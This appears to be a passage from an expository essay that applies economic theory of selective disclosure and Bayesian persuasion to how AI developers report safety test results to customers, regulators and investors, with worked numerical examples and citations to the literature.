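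The audience should interpret the score differently depending on how many runs there were. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2018) compares an evaluator who sees randomly chosen results with one who sees the same number of results picked by a biased researcher from a larger set. Suppose a regulator wants to approve models with a true mean of 75 and refuse those with a true mean of 70. Both kinds of model are equally common, and wrongly approving is as bad as wrongly refusing.

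| What the regulator sees | What it believes it sees | Pass mark | Weak models approved | Strong models refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run | One run | 72.5 | 31% | 31% |
| Best of two | One run | 72.5 | 52% | 10% |
| Best of ten | One run | 72.5 | 97.5% | Almost none |
| Best of ten | Best of ten | 79.0 | 31% | 9% |
| Average of ten | Average of ten | 72.5 | 6% | 6% |

If the regulator doesn't suspect that the developer reported the best of ten scores, that score is nearly useless to it, because almost every model passes. If it knows about the ten runs and raises its pass mark to 79, it wrongly approves no more models than it would after one random run and wrongly refuses far fewer. The best score is therefore more informative than the score from one random run, but only if the regulator knows how the developer selected it.

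This happens because very high scores are rare under a normal distribution, so the best of ten runs varies less than a single run, with a standard deviation of about 2.9 instead of 5. Di Tillio and colleagues prove that the result depends on the shape of the noise. Let F be the cumulative distribution of the noise, the probability that it falls below a given value. When the audience sees one selected result, more runs make that result more accurate if log(−log F) is concave and less accurate if it is convex. Normal noise meets the first condition. Exponential noise, which produces extreme high scores more often, meets the second, and the best of ten would then have a standard deviation of about 6.2.

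The Gumbel distribution lies between them, because selection raises every score by the same amount and leaves the spread unchanged. An audience that knows the number of runs can subtract that amount and be just as well informed as it would be without selection. Di Tillio and colleagues show that an audience that doesn't know the number, and so can't make this correction, is always worse off in the Gumbel case. With normal noise, an audience that is unsure whether it sees one run or the better of two often still does better than it would with one random run, unless it was inclined to approve from the start.

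Being completely unaware of selection does not necessarily harm the regulator either. In the example, when the regulator mistakes the best of two runs for a single run, the share of weak models it approves rises by 21 percentage points and the share of strong models it refuses falls by 21, so the two changes offset each other. A regulator that strongly favored refusal would benefit, because its pass mark would be too high for most weak models to reach even with a second try. These results offer little reassurance when the developer can run the test ten times.

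Selective reporting can lead two audiences to different conclusions even if the developer gives both the same score. If it publishes a score of 77.7, a regulator that has seen the log of all ten runs can work out that the model's mean score is probably close to 70. A customer who assumes there was only one run has no reason to make that correction.

Developers may come to regret being free to withhold results. If audiences assume that a reported score is the best of ten runs, they will infer a true mean of 62.3 from a score of 70, even when the developer ran the test only once. That developer has to run the test ten times to keep up. It would prefer to prove that it ran the test once, but a log of one run doesn't rule out others. Di Tillio and colleagues find that, with Gumbel noise, the researcher's spending on extra runs is a pure loss when the evaluator correctly anticipates them.

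Regulators may still have reason to tolerate some selection. Suppose a regulator undecided between approval and refusal insists on seeing every run. In a symmetric example with normal noise, the researcher's chance of approval is then one half however many runs it carries out, even if it carries out none, so it has no reason to pay for tests. If the regulator instead asks for one result and lets the researcher choose the better of two, the chance of approval rises above one half. The researcher may then find testing worthwhile, which would give the regulator some evidence instead of none. This argument no longer holds if the regulator can order the tests.

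Real evaluators may also fail to make the right correction. *Persuasion Bias in Science* tested an earlier version of this theory in the laboratory. People playing the researcher manipulated samples as predicted, but those playing the evaluator departed significantly from the predictions. In the experiment, being able to manipulate samples always benefited the researchers. In the theory it can hurt them, because an evaluator who was inclined to approve may use the better information to refuse more often.

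### News that an opponent would use

The discussion so far has assumed that every audience prefers a higher score. But proof that a model is highly capable might attract investors and alarm a regulator, as in the cheap-talk examples. A developer's silence about such a result is therefore harder to interpret.

Suppose the model's capability is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and investors and the regulator both know that the developer has measured it. Investors value the company at whatever they expect the capability to be. The regulator imposes restrictions if it expects a capability of 0.8 or more, and these cost the developer 0.6. The developer must publish the result or tell nobody. In one equilibrium, it publishes only results between 0.43 and 0.8. The capabilities of all the silent developers average 0.43, so investors value a silent company at 0.43 and the regulator does not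 restrict it. A developer below 0.43 stays silent because publishing would lower its valuation. A developer above 0.8 stays silent to avoid the restrictions. With a capability of 0.9, for example, it would be left with 0.3 after publishing, compared with 0.43 if it stayed silent.

Disclosing results to each audience privately would solve the problem in this example. Investors would know that a developer silent toward them was hiding a low capability, and the regulator would know that one silent toward it was hiding a high one, so unraveling would work for each audience. When a developer is silent publicly, it could be hiding either. In another equilibrium, the developer publishes everything because both audiences assume that a silent developer's capability is zero. Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium the parties will reach.

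The example follows the logic of *Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990), in which a firm faces an opponent that is more likely to take a harmful action after good news. Smith notes that in some equilibria the firm discloses only moderate values. *Disclosure Policies with Multiple Users* (Newman and Sansing, 1993) also treats disclosure as a problem of serving several users at once.

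*Financial disclosure policy in an entry game* (Darrough and Stoughton, 1990) models an established firm that wants to impress investors without attracting a competitor to its market. According to Smith's summary, the firm discloses everything when the market is already optimistic or entry is cheap. The competitor will probably enter anyway, so the firm may as well impress its investors. When the market is pessimistic or entry is expensive, the firm's news could change the competitor's decision, and there are equilibria with partial or no disclosure. The threat of competition can therefore encourage openness if staying silent wouldn't keep the competitor out.

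A firm's willingness to publish good news also depends on what the news is about. Smith distinguishes good news about the firm alone, such as a cheaper production method, from good news about the whole market, such as high demand. The firm is happy to publish the first kind because it discourages competitors, whereas the second kind attracts them. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would be more willing to publish proof that its own safeguards work than proof that a whole type of product is safe to sell, if the second proof would encourage others to sell it too.

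Even this distinction doesn't always hold. Darrough (1993), in *Disclosure Policy and Competition*, studied two firms that decide on a disclosure policy before they learn anything. If they compete by choosing how much to produce, they commit to sharing information about their costs but not about demand, and if they compete on price, they do the opposite. Smith concludes that the predictions are so sensitive to such assumptions that they are hard to test, and warns against representing every competitive harm by a fixed cost c.

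### Penalties for staying silent

A regulator can also penalize developers for withholding results. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms with a legal duty to disclose material information still weigh the costs of complying against the damages they would pay if caught. In the uniform example with q = 0.5, a developer that faces an expected penalty of 0.1 for hiding a score hides scores below 0.32 instead of 0.41. The public's estimate for a silent developer rises slightly, to 0.42, because silence is now more likely to come from a developer that never ran the test. This higher estimate offsets part of the penalty. The penalty would have to reach 0.5, the public's initial estimate, before the developer showed every score.

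Some firms disclose information voluntarily to keep regulators from requiring it. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, find that firms threatened with stricter rules increase their disclosures, but mostly by just enough to prevent the rules. Managers and investors may both prefer this to regulation when investment risk is low. In many cases, though, voluntary disclosure prevents regulation only if some firms disclose more than others. Each firm would rather leave the extra disclosure to its competitors, and if they all do so, they fail to avoid regulation.

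## Designing tests and reports in advance to persuade several audiences

A developer may be more persuasive if it chooses its tests and the form of its report before it knows how its model will perform, rather than withholding results from tests it has already run. Information design assumes that the developer announces its rule for testing and reporting and follows it.

### Why the best test passes some unsafe models

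In Kamenica and Gentzkow's example of the prosecutor and the judge, the judge initially thinks a defendant has a 0.3 probability of being guilty, and convicts if that probability rises to 0.5 or above. An investigation that always revealed the truth would lead to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor's best investigation implicates every guilty defendant and 3/7 of the innocent ones. The judge convicts everyone it implicates, which is 60% of all defendants, and half of those convicted are guilty. The judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to maximize convictions, but convicting is still a reasonable response to the evidence.

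In the release example, the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.6, and the thresholds are 0.7 for the customer and 0.9 for the regulator. A perfect test would lead each audience to accept the 60% of models that are safe. Suppose instead that every safe model passes and an unsafe one passes with probability x. A model that passes is then safe with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4x). This equals 0.9 when x is 1/6, so the regulator permits 0.6/0.9, or 66.7%, of models. If the developer only needs to persuade the customer, it can raise x to 9/14, or about 64%, and the customer buys 0.6/0.7, or 85.7%, of models.

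The developer can't do better, because the posteriors have to average 0.6. If the posterior is t after a pass and zero after a failure, the chance of a pass is 0.6/t. Raising the regulator's posterior to 0.95 would make a pass less likely for no benefit, since 0.9 is enough. Leaving the regulator at 0.3 after a failure would also make a pass less likely for no benefit, since the regulator refuses at 0.3 just as it does at zero. A customer who is exactly on the borderline might refuse, but aiming for 0.71 instead of 0.7 lowers the chance of a pass by only about one percentage point.

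On average, a customer on the borderline does no better with the test than by never buying, because the harm from the unsafe models it buys cancels the benefit of the safe ones. The customer can do better by checking for itself. Suppose that after seeing the developer's result, it can run the earlier test that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass. The customer then buys at most 70% of models instead of 86%, even if the developer redesigns its own test in response.

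The advantage of a lax test also depends on the audience facing a yes-or-no decision. In the earlier cheap-talk example, where the regulator wanted a restriction tighter by b than the developer did, a developer that could commit to a reporting rule would choose to report the risk exactly. Vagueness would make the restriction less accurate without making the regulator any less strict. Kamenica and Gentzkow similarly find that a lobbyist who funds a study to influence a politician's choice of policy does best with a study that reveals either everything or nothing, depending on how much the lobbyist's preferred policy changes with the facts.

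### One public report or two private ones

With a public report, the customer and the regulator hold the same belief. If the developer values a yes from each equally, its payoff is 0 when their belief is below 0.7, 1 when it is at least 0.7 but below 0.9, and 2 when it is 0.9 or more. Kamenica and Gentzkow's general method is to plot this payoff against the belief and find the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The curve's height at the prior is the most the developer can get on average. Here the curve rises in a straight line from zero to a payoff of 2 at a belief of 0.9, so its height at the prior of 0.6 is 1.33. The regulator's test achieves this payoff, with both audiences accepting 66.7% of models. The customer's test would win more sales but no permissions, so the developer would choose it for a public report only if it valued a sale more than 3.5 times as much as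 a permission.

With private reports, the developer can give each audience the result of its own test. The customer then buys 85.7% of models and the regulator permits 66.7%, for a total payoff of 1.52. The developer could do this with one test score and two pass marks, telling each audience only whether the model reached that audience's mark. Every model that passed for the regulator would also pass for the customer. The table compares this nested design with the public report and with a separated design in which no unsafe model passes for both audiences.

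| Outcome per 1,000 models | Public report | Private, nested | Private, separated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept a safe model | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| Both accept an unsafe model | 67 | 67 | 0 |
| Only the customer accepts | 0 | 190 | 257 |
| Only the regulator accepts | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Neither accepts | 333 | 143 | 76 |

In 19% of cases under the nested design, the customer buys a model that the regulator refuses, and the model is unsafe in all of these cases. The customer's belief that the model has a 0.7 probability of being safe is correct given what it has seen, but if it learned of the refusal, that probability would fall to zero and it would not buy. With private reports instead of a public one, the customer buys 190 more models per 1,000, all of them unsafe. The regulator permits the same number of safe models and the same number of unsafe models either way, so it may see no reason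 to object.

The separated design gives each audience the same mixture of safe and unsafe models as the nested one. Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy (2024), in *Feasible Conditional Belief Distributions*, explain why the developer can choose freely between the two designs. Rational audiences can't disagree arbitrarily often overall, but once the true state is fixed (here, whether the model is safe), there are no further limits on how the developer may combine their beliefs. The developer can therefore choose a distribution of beliefs for each audience separately, then decide, for safe and unsafe models in turn, which beliefs should occur together.

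The best combination depends on how the developer values joint acceptance. Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, find the optimal private policy for a sender whose payoff is supermodular, meaning that each acceptance is worth more when others have already accepted. They also solve the opposite, submodular case when the payoff depends only on how many audiences accept. In the release example, the nested design is best if a sale is worth more with permission than without it. The separated design is best if either acceptance alone would keep the company in business, because 92% of models are accepted by at least one audience, compared with 86% in the nested design.

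If the customer cannot use a model without the regulator's permission, the developer benefits only when both accept it. The regulator will permit at most 66.7% of models, and the public report already reaches that limit, so private reports add nothing. They help the developer in this example only if some sales can go ahead without permission, perhaps because the regulator's decision covers only some uses of the model or only one country.

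Private messages can also help a sender when the news is bad. In an example from Arieli and colleagues, a manager knows whether a project is promising, while two workers initially think the chances are even. The manager especially wants at least one worker to stay optimistic when the project is bad. In that case, the best policy is to let one worker, picked at random, learn the truth, while the other comes to think the project has a 2/3 chance of being good. If the manager had to tell both workers the same thing, the best option for a bad project would be no better than saying nothing and leaving them both at 1/2.

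### When reports leak

A developer that uses private reports has to consider what each audience will learn about the others. Shaki, Gan and Kraus (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Externalities*, study semi-private persuasion, in which the messages are private but everyone can see what the others do. In the release example, the customer would then see every refusal by the regulator. The developer could still sell some refused models, but only by arranging for the regulator to refuse some safe ones too, and it would lose more acceptances than it gained. Its best payoff is therefore 1.33, the same as with a public report. Publishing the regulator's decisions would protect the customer just as well as publishing the test results would.

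Occasional leaks are much less effective if the developer expects them. Suppose the customer learns of a quarter of the regulator's refusals and otherwise hears nothing about the decision. The developer can lower the customer's pass mark so that 254 refused models per 1,000 pass for the customer instead of 190. News of the refusal stops about 63 of these sales, and the other 190 go ahead. A customer who receives a pass and hears of no refusal still has a belief of 0.7. The developer can fully offset the leaks this way until 43% of refusals reach the customer, at which point it is telling the customer that every model has passed.

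The developer loses nothing if the leak runs in the other direction and the regulator sees the customer's reports as well as its own. In the nested design, the extra reports would not change the regulator's decisions, because every model it permits has also passed for the customer. Requiring developers to send the regulator everything they tell customers would therefore leave the customer no better off in this theoretical model. In practice, the regulator would know which unsafe models customers were buying and could warn them, but the theoretical model leaves this out.

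Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Channel Bayesian Persuasion*, show that only this kind of one-way relationship matters when comparing arrangements of channels for a sender. Each channel reaches some of the audiences, and one audience information-dominates another if it sees every channel that the other sees. The sender can do at least as well with one arrangement as with another, whatever the audiences' priors and everyone's payoffs, if and only if every dominating pair in the first also exists in the second. Fully private channels have no dominating pairs, so no arrangement is better for the sender.

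Channels that overlap heavily can be just as good for the sender as private ones. Suppose there are three channels, A, B and C. The customer sees A and B, the regulator sees B and C, and the investors see A and C. Each channel reaches two audiences, but no audience sees everything that another sees. To tell the customer privately whether a model passed, the developer sends a random 0 or 1 on channel A. On channel B it sends the same digit if the model passed and the other digit if it failed. The customer compares the two digits and learns the result, while the regulator and the investors each see only one meaningless digit. With four channels, a developer could send private messages to six audiences, each seeing a different pair of channels.

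Real developers are unlikely to encrypt their safety reports, but splitting information between documents can have a similar effect. A public report might give the failure rate on "test suite 7", while a customer's contract explains what suite 7 tests. Someone with only one of the two documents would learn little, so the number of people who received each document would be a poor guide to how many understood the result.

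These results become harder to apply when audiences care about each other's decisions. Shaki and colleagues give the example of a drug company trying to persuade a committee that votes by majority. Junior members benefit if they vote against an unsafe drug and the majority approves it anyway, because they can say they warned against it. Their votes then depend on how they expect others to vote as well as on their own beliefs about the drug. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that in such cases their method doesn't extend easily to private messages. Babichenko and colleagues' comparison of channels still holds, though finding the best design can be computationally hard.

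### What could bind the developer to its rule

All of these designs require the developer to follow its reporting rule after it has seen the results. If it could report a pass for a model that failed, its reports would be cheap talk.

Kamenica and Gentzkow describe several things that can bind a sender. One is the law, as in *Brady v. Maryland*, where the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused. A prosecutor who wants convictions will disclose the rest voluntarily. Contracts and reputation can bind an organization to its usual procedures. A sender may also have to make its choice of test public, as researchers do when they register a clinical trial before enrolling patients. Or the audience may watch the test, as when a software company offers a free trial. These arrangements suit public tests better than private reports, because a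 customer who sees only the report it receives can't check what the developer told the regulator.

The developer does not have to promise to publish every result. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that it can achieve the same outcomes if it chooses the test publicly and can withhold the result but not falsify it. By the unraveling argument, an audience that knows which test the developer ran will treat an unpublished result as a failure.

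*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) examines a sender who can sometimes rewrite the report. The audience receives the official report with probability χ, which measures the sender's credibility. Otherwise the sender picks the message after learning the facts, and the audience can't tell which has happened. In the release example, a developer that can pick the message always reports a pass. If χ is 0.9, the regulator will still accept a pass as long as the official test passes only 7% of unsafe models instead of 17%. If χ is 5/6, the official test has to be perfect. Below 5/6, even a perfect test can't raise the regulator's belief that a model is safe to 0.9, and the share of models the regulator permits falls from 66.7% to zero.

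The customer is easier to persuade because its threshold is lower, and it continues to buy as long as credibility χ is at least 5/14, or about 0.36. With a public report and credibility just below 5/6, the developer would therefore stop trying to persuade the regulator and design the test for the customer. The customer would buy 85.7% of models instead of 66.7%, so the loss of credibility would lead to more sales of unsafe models.

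An audience can also benefit from a sender's weaker credibility. Lipnowski and colleagues describe a national leader who uses a central bank's report to attract investment from a firm, which can invest 0, 1 or 2. With full credibility, average investment is 1.5 and the firm's average profit is 1/4. When credibility falls to 2/3, the leader must commission a fully revealing report for the firm to believe any good news. Average investment falls to 4/3 and the firm's profit rises to 1/3. If credibility falls any further, the leader does best by providing no information, and investment drops to 1.

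Outsiders may be able to check a developer's overall record even if they can't check individual reports. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, call a disclosure policy credible if the sender can't gain by tampering with its messages without changing how often each one appears. They find that every policy is credible when the sender's payoff doesn't depend on the facts. For example, if a developer has promised that two-thirds of its models will pass and outsiders can count the passes, it can cheat only by passing a model that should fail and failing one that should pass. A developer that gains the same from every pass has no reason to do this. But the check requires many comparable reports, and a company that releases a few very different models each year may not provide enough.

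### Tests that nobody else knows about

A developer may carry out the test it promised, report the result honestly and then run further tests in secret. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, study a sender that does this and reveals only the additional results it likes. In their model, the audience doesn't know how many extra tests the sender can run. Their motivating example is drug companies, which register their trials before approval but sometimes conceal or delay the results of later ones.

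The freedom to run secret tests can hurt the developer. Suppose it values a sale four times as much as the regulator's permission and must report publicly, so it uses the test designed for the customer. After a pass, the customer and the regulator both put the probability that the model is safe at 0.7, which is high enough only for the customer. If the developer could also secretly run a conclusive test, it would publish proof that the model was safe, which would persuade the regulator too, but hide proof that it was unsafe. A pass published without that proof therefore makes the customer suspicious. If there is a 25% chance that the developer has run the secret test, the customer's probability falls from 0.7 to 0.64, and it no longer buys. The developer then has to make its public test stricter to persuade the customer again.

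Dai and colleagues call a belief credible if the sender couldn't gain by proving any of the states that the audience still considers possible. In the example, a belief of 0.7 is not credible, because the developer could also get the regulator's permission by proving that the model is safe. The developer is then certain to lose some of its payoff if the audience considers many different numbers of secret tests reasonably likely. Under the public design that aims for 0.9, by contrast, both audiences accept after a pass and know that the model is unsafe after a failure. Hidden tests can't improve on either outcome, so there is an equilibrium in which the developer gets its full payoff.

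The developer's problem arises because the audience doesn't know how many tests the developer can run. If everyone knew it could run exactly three more, it could run three meaningless tests and publish them all to prove it was hiding nothing. If the audience is almost certain of the number, the developer can still get close to its full payoff. But if there is no upper limit on the number of tests, the audience can always suspect one more hidden test, and there is another equilibrium in which the developer has to reveal everything from the start.

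*Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion for the sender. In its model, every test is secret, and the sender can run at least one but shows only the results it chooses. In some equilibria, the sender still does as well as it would with full commitment. In the release example, the developer would repeat one test as often as it can and report a single pass to the regulator if it gets any. If there is an even chance after each run that it can run another, an unsafe model with a 1/11 chance of passing each run has a 1/6 chance of passing at least once, the same as in the best design with commitment. A single pass taken at face value would justify a belief of 0.94 that the model is safe, but the regulator allows for the hidden runs and arrives at 0.9.

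The two papers disagree partly because they make different assumptions about how an audience reacts to evidence it didn't expect. In Arieli and Stewart's main result, the audience can draw any conclusion from such evidence. In the example where a sale is worth four times as much as a permission, the regulator could see conclusive proof of safety and still refuse, so the developer would not be tempted to look for that proof. Dai and colleagues assume that the audience believes proof when it sees it, which is more plausible for a regulator. But Arieli and Stewart point out that ruling out beliefs that contradict the evidence matters only if some test can exclude a state entirely, and no real safety test can do that.

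Fréchette and colleagues tested the effect of commitment in the laboratory. In theory, senders should use commitment to reveal less than unraveling would force them to when the audience can verify their messages, and more than cheap talk could when it can't. The participants' behavior changed in these directions, but some senders seemed not to notice that they were committed, and revealed too much when their messages were verifiable and too little when they were not. Verifiable messages therefore gave receivers an advantage that the theory had not predicted.

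## How far apart the beliefs of rational audiences can be pushed

A developer that reports privately can leave a customer 70% sure a model is safe when the regulator knows it is not. But whatever tests and reports the developer chooses, there are limits to how wide such gaps can be and how often they can occur.

The limits assume that both audiences start from the same prior, apply Bayes' rule correctly and know how the developer decides what to report to whom, so they differ only in the reports they see. The limits cover withheld results as well as designed tests, because an audience that knows when a developer stays silent can treat silence as a report. A pattern of beliefs consists of every pair of beliefs the two audiences might hold and how often each pair occurs. Economists call a pattern feasible if it can arise under these assumptions.

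### Why opposite certainties are impossible

If a customer and a regulator both reason correctly, the customer can't be certain that a model is safe while the regulator is certain that the same model is unsafe. Of the models the customer considers 90% likely to be safe, 90% are safe, and every model it is certain is safe is in fact safe. In the same way, every model the regulator is certain is unsafe is in fact unsafe, and no model can be both safe and unsafe.

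This rules out some patterns of belief that look possible when each audience is considered separately. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs (Through Examples)*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2021) consider two audiences with a prior of 0.5. In every case, one audience becomes certain that a claim is true and the other becomes certain that it is false, with each audience taking each side half the time. Each audience's posterior averages 0.5, as Bayes' rule requires, but no reports could produce this pattern.

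Two audiences can be nearly certain of opposite things, but not often. Suppose the customer's belief that a model is safe is at least 0.9 and the regulator's is at most 0.1. At most 10% of the models the regulator rates that low are safe, and at most 10% of the models the customer rates that high are unsafe. Every model they clash over is either safe or unsafe, so it falls into one of these two minorities, and the clashes can't outnumber the two combined. The same reasoning applies when the audiences swap places. Since no audience can rate the same model both high and low, adding the two cases gives a limit of 20% of all models. *Contradictory Predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) credits this argument to Jim Pitman.

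### How wide and how frequent the gaps can be

The exact limit is slightly lower. For any d below one half, two posteriors can differ by 1 − d or more with a probability of at most

2d/(1 + d)

*Bounds on the Probability of Radically Different Opinions* (Burdzy and Pitman, 2019) proved this when each audience has only two possible final beliefs, and Burdzy and Pal proved the general case.

| Gap between the two beliefs | Greatest possible frequency |
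|---|---|
| 0.6 or more | 57% |
| 0.7 or more | 46% |
| 0.8 or more | 33% |
| 0.9 or more | 18% |
| 0.99 or more | 2% |

An example from Burdzy and Pitman reaches the 18% limit. Of every 11 models, 9 are safe and 2 are unsafe. The developer reports a pass to both audiences for each safe model. For one of the unsafe models, it tells the customer the truth and reports a pass to the regulator, and for the other it does the reverse. Each audience sees 10 passes, 9 of them for safe models, so it should assign a probability of 0.9 that a model reported as a pass is safe. For the 2 unsafe models, which are 18% of the total, one audience puts the probability of safety at 0.9 and the other puts it at zero.

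The prior in this example is 9/11, or 0.82. From a prior of 0.6, the developer can reach the same limit by first publishing a report that moves everyone's belief to either 0.82 or 0.18. If it moves to 0.82, the developer continues as above. If it moves to 0.18, the developer uses the mirror image of the example, in which 2 models in 11 are safe and one audience learns of each.

Burdzy and Pitman show that the average gap between the two audiences' beliefs is at most 2p(1 − p), where p is the prior. At a prior of 0.6, this limit is 0.48, and the developer reaches it by telling one audience everything and the other nothing. The gap is then 0.4 for the 60% of models that are safe and 0.6 for the 40% that are unsafe. This policy produces the largest average gap but never a gap of 0.9, so a developer that wanted to divide its audiences would have to choose between constant moderate disagreement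 and occasional extreme disagreement.

A developer that only wants to win acceptances creates less disagreement than this. In the release example, the nested private design gives an average gap of 0.27, and the separated design gives 0.36.

Confident priors reduce the possible disagreement. At a prior of 0.95 the average gap can't exceed 0.095, so a gap of 0.9 can occur at most 10.6% of the time. Sorokin (2026) also points out in *Two-Sided Plausibility Constraints in Persuasion* that if an audience's own information rules out every value above some level, no later report can raise its estimate above that level.

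### When one audience's confidence predicts the other's doubt

When two audiences learn about the same model, their beliefs can tend to move in opposite directions. In *Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs*, Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2020) measure this by the covariance, the average product of the two beliefs' differences from the prior. They prove that at a prior of 0.5, the covariance can't fall below −1/32. The following pattern reaches that value.

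| Models out of 800 | Truth | Customer's belief | Regulator's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | Safe | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| 100 | Safe | 1/4 | 1 |
| 300 | Unsafe | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| 100 | Unsafe | 3/4 | 0 |

Suppose a developer has 800 models, half of them safe, and wants to produce a covariance of −1/32 between the customer's and the regulator's beliefs. It sends the customer a favorable report for three-quarters of the safe models and one-quarter of the unsafe ones. It tells the regulator whether a model is safe only when the customer's report is misleading. Both audiences' beliefs are correct, since 300 of the 400 models that the customer puts at 3/4 are safe, and so are half of the 600 that the regulator leaves at 1/2. Those 600 add nothing to the covariance because the regulator's belief hasn't moved. For each of the other 200, the customer's belief moves 1/4 in the wrong direction and the regulator's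 moves 1/2 in the right one, which contributes −1/8. These 200 are a quarter of the models, so the average is −1/32.

A customer whose belief is 3/4 can work out that the regulator's belief averages 3/8, while a customer whose belief is 1/4 can work out that it averages 5/8. A more confident customer should therefore expect a less confident regulator. But if the two compared beliefs, they would know the truth about all 800 models.

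The developer can make two audiences' beliefs agree much more strongly than it can make them oppose each other. At a prior of 1/2, the covariance between the beliefs can't fall below −1/32, but it would be 1/4 if the developer told both audiences the truth. *Coherent distributions* (Kravchenko, 2024) extends the lower limit to other priors. For a prior p between 1/3 and 2/3, the limit is −p(1 − p)/8, which is −0.03 when p is 0.6. The correlation, which adjusts for how much each belief varies, can get arbitrarily close to −1. But in an example from Burdzy and Pitman with a correlation of −0.9, neither audience's belief ever rises above 0.1.

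### The no-trade test

A general test for feasibility is whether a broker could make money from the audiences' disagreement. Suppose the prior probability that a model is safe is 0.5, and each audience's belief ends up at 0.9 half the time and at 0.1 half the time. A certificate pays 1 if the model is safe and nothing if it isn't. A broker who knows both beliefs sells the customer a certificate for 0.9 whenever the customer's belief is 0.9, and buys one from the regulator for 0.1 whenever the regulator's belief is 0.1. Each audience trades at the price it thinks the certificate is worth and learns nothing new from the offer. If the beliefs are correct, both audiences break even on average, so the broker must too.

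The broker receives 0.45 per model on average and pays 0.05, leaving 0.40. It can lose money only when it sells a certificate without buying one, because it must then supply one of its own, worth at most 1. This happens when both audiences are at 0.9. If that occurred less than 40% of the time, the broker would be guaranteed a profit on average, which is impossible. So both audiences must be at 0.9 at least 40% of the time. Since each is at 0.9 only half the time, the customer can be at 0.9 with the regulator at 0.1 in at most 10% of cases, and the reverse can happen in at most 10%. The two must therefore agree at least 80% of the time.

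The same reasoning works for any pattern of beliefs. Let x be the customer's belief and y the regulator's. The broker sells to the customer when x is in some set A and buys from the regulator when y is in some set B. A feasible pattern must satisfy

(average receipts from sales) − (average payments for purchases) ≤ P(x is in A and y is not in B)

for every choice of A and B, and also when the customer and regulator exchange roles. Philip Dawid, Morris DeGroot and Julia Mortera proved an equivalent condition in 1995 and showed that any pattern that meets it is feasible. Arieli and colleagues supplied the interpretation in terms of trade.

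They also connect the test to a 1976 theorem by Robert Aumann, usually summarized as saying that rational people with a common prior can't agree to disagree. If the customer is in A exactly when the regulator is in B, both audiences know when this happens and the right-hand side is zero, so the audiences' average beliefs in those cases must be equal. The no-trade condition extends this result to cases where each audience is only fairly sure what the other believes, and limits their disagreement according to how often they are wrong about each other.

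### More than two audiences

With three or more audiences, a set of beliefs can be possible for every pair but impossible for the whole group. Suppose three audiences' beliefs are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. Any two of the audiences could hold such beliefs, but all three couldn't, because a broker who bought certificates from everyone below 1/3 and sold them to everyone above 2/3 would make an average profit of at least 1/9 per model. Arieli and colleagues show that a full test for several audiences must also let the broker trade fractions of a certificate. They also find that a developer can give informative, independent beliefs to only a limited number of audiences.

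Cichomski and Osękowski (2022), in *Contradictory predictions with multiple agents*, prove that the maximum frequency of extreme disagreement between at least two audiences grows in proportion to the number of audiences. The probabilities that two of them assign can differ by at least 0.9 up to 18% of the time with two audiences, 36% with four and 100% with eleven. The largest possible average gap between the most and least confident audiences rises from 0.5 with two audiences to 0.67 with four and 0.75 with five. A journalist who contrasts the two most opposed groups among many should therefore expect a wider gap than one who compares two groups chosen in advance.

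The answer changes if disagreement means how widely beliefs vary across the whole population. *A Population's Feasible Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2022) measures this by the average variance of beliefs and shows that it can't exceed p(1 − p)/4, however large the population. With an even number of people, the developer reaches this limit by telling half of them everything and the other half nothing. With an odd number, splitting people this way isn't always best. For three people and a prior of 0.5, the developer can produce more variance by telling one person the truth and giving the other two imprecise reports that leave each with a belief of 1/3 or 2/3.

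### Different priors

The limits on the gap between the audiences' beliefs no longer hold if the audiences start from different priors, since they may be far apart before the developer reports anything. But one audience still cannot become certain that the model is safe while the other becomes certain that it is unsafe, as long as both initially consider either possible and know how the reports arise. This is because a report that proves safety can never occur for an unsafe model, whatever anyone believed beforehand.

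Evidence should usually bring the beliefs of rational audiences closer together. In *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) prove that when two audiences have different priors, each expects more informative evidence to move the other's belief further toward its own prior. Both also expect such evidence to reduce their disagreement.

Two rational audiences can both expect a test result to bring their beliefs closer together and still end up further apart. Suppose a customer thinks the probability that a model is safe is 0.95, a regulator thinks it is 0.80, and both see the result of a test that 90% of safe models and 30% of unsafe models pass. A pass moves them to 0.98 and 0.92, while a failure moves them to 0.73 and 0.36. Before the result, the customer expects the gap to shrink from 0.15 to about 0.10 on average, and the regulator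 expects it to shrink to about 0.13. After a failure, the gap grows to 0.37, although both beliefs fall. If the audiences agree on what a single public result means for a yes-or-no question, that result can't make one of them more confident and the other less so.

### Several kinds of safety

This last restriction weakens when safety has more than one dimension. Suppose a model may or may not resist misuse, and may or may not be reliable. Two audiences hold these priors, adapted from an example by Danenberg (2026), in *Bayesian Polarization*:

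| | Customer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both respects | 3/8 | 1/8 |
| Resists misuse only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Reliable only | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Safe in neither respect | 1/8 | 3/8 |

The developer then publishes proof that both properties depend on the same safeguard, so the model has either both or neither. The proof does not show which. The customer's belief that the model resists misuse rises from 5/8 to 3/4, and the regulator's falls from 3/8 to 1/4. Their beliefs about reliability move apart in the same way. The gap between them on each question has doubled, although both reasoned correctly from the same public document.

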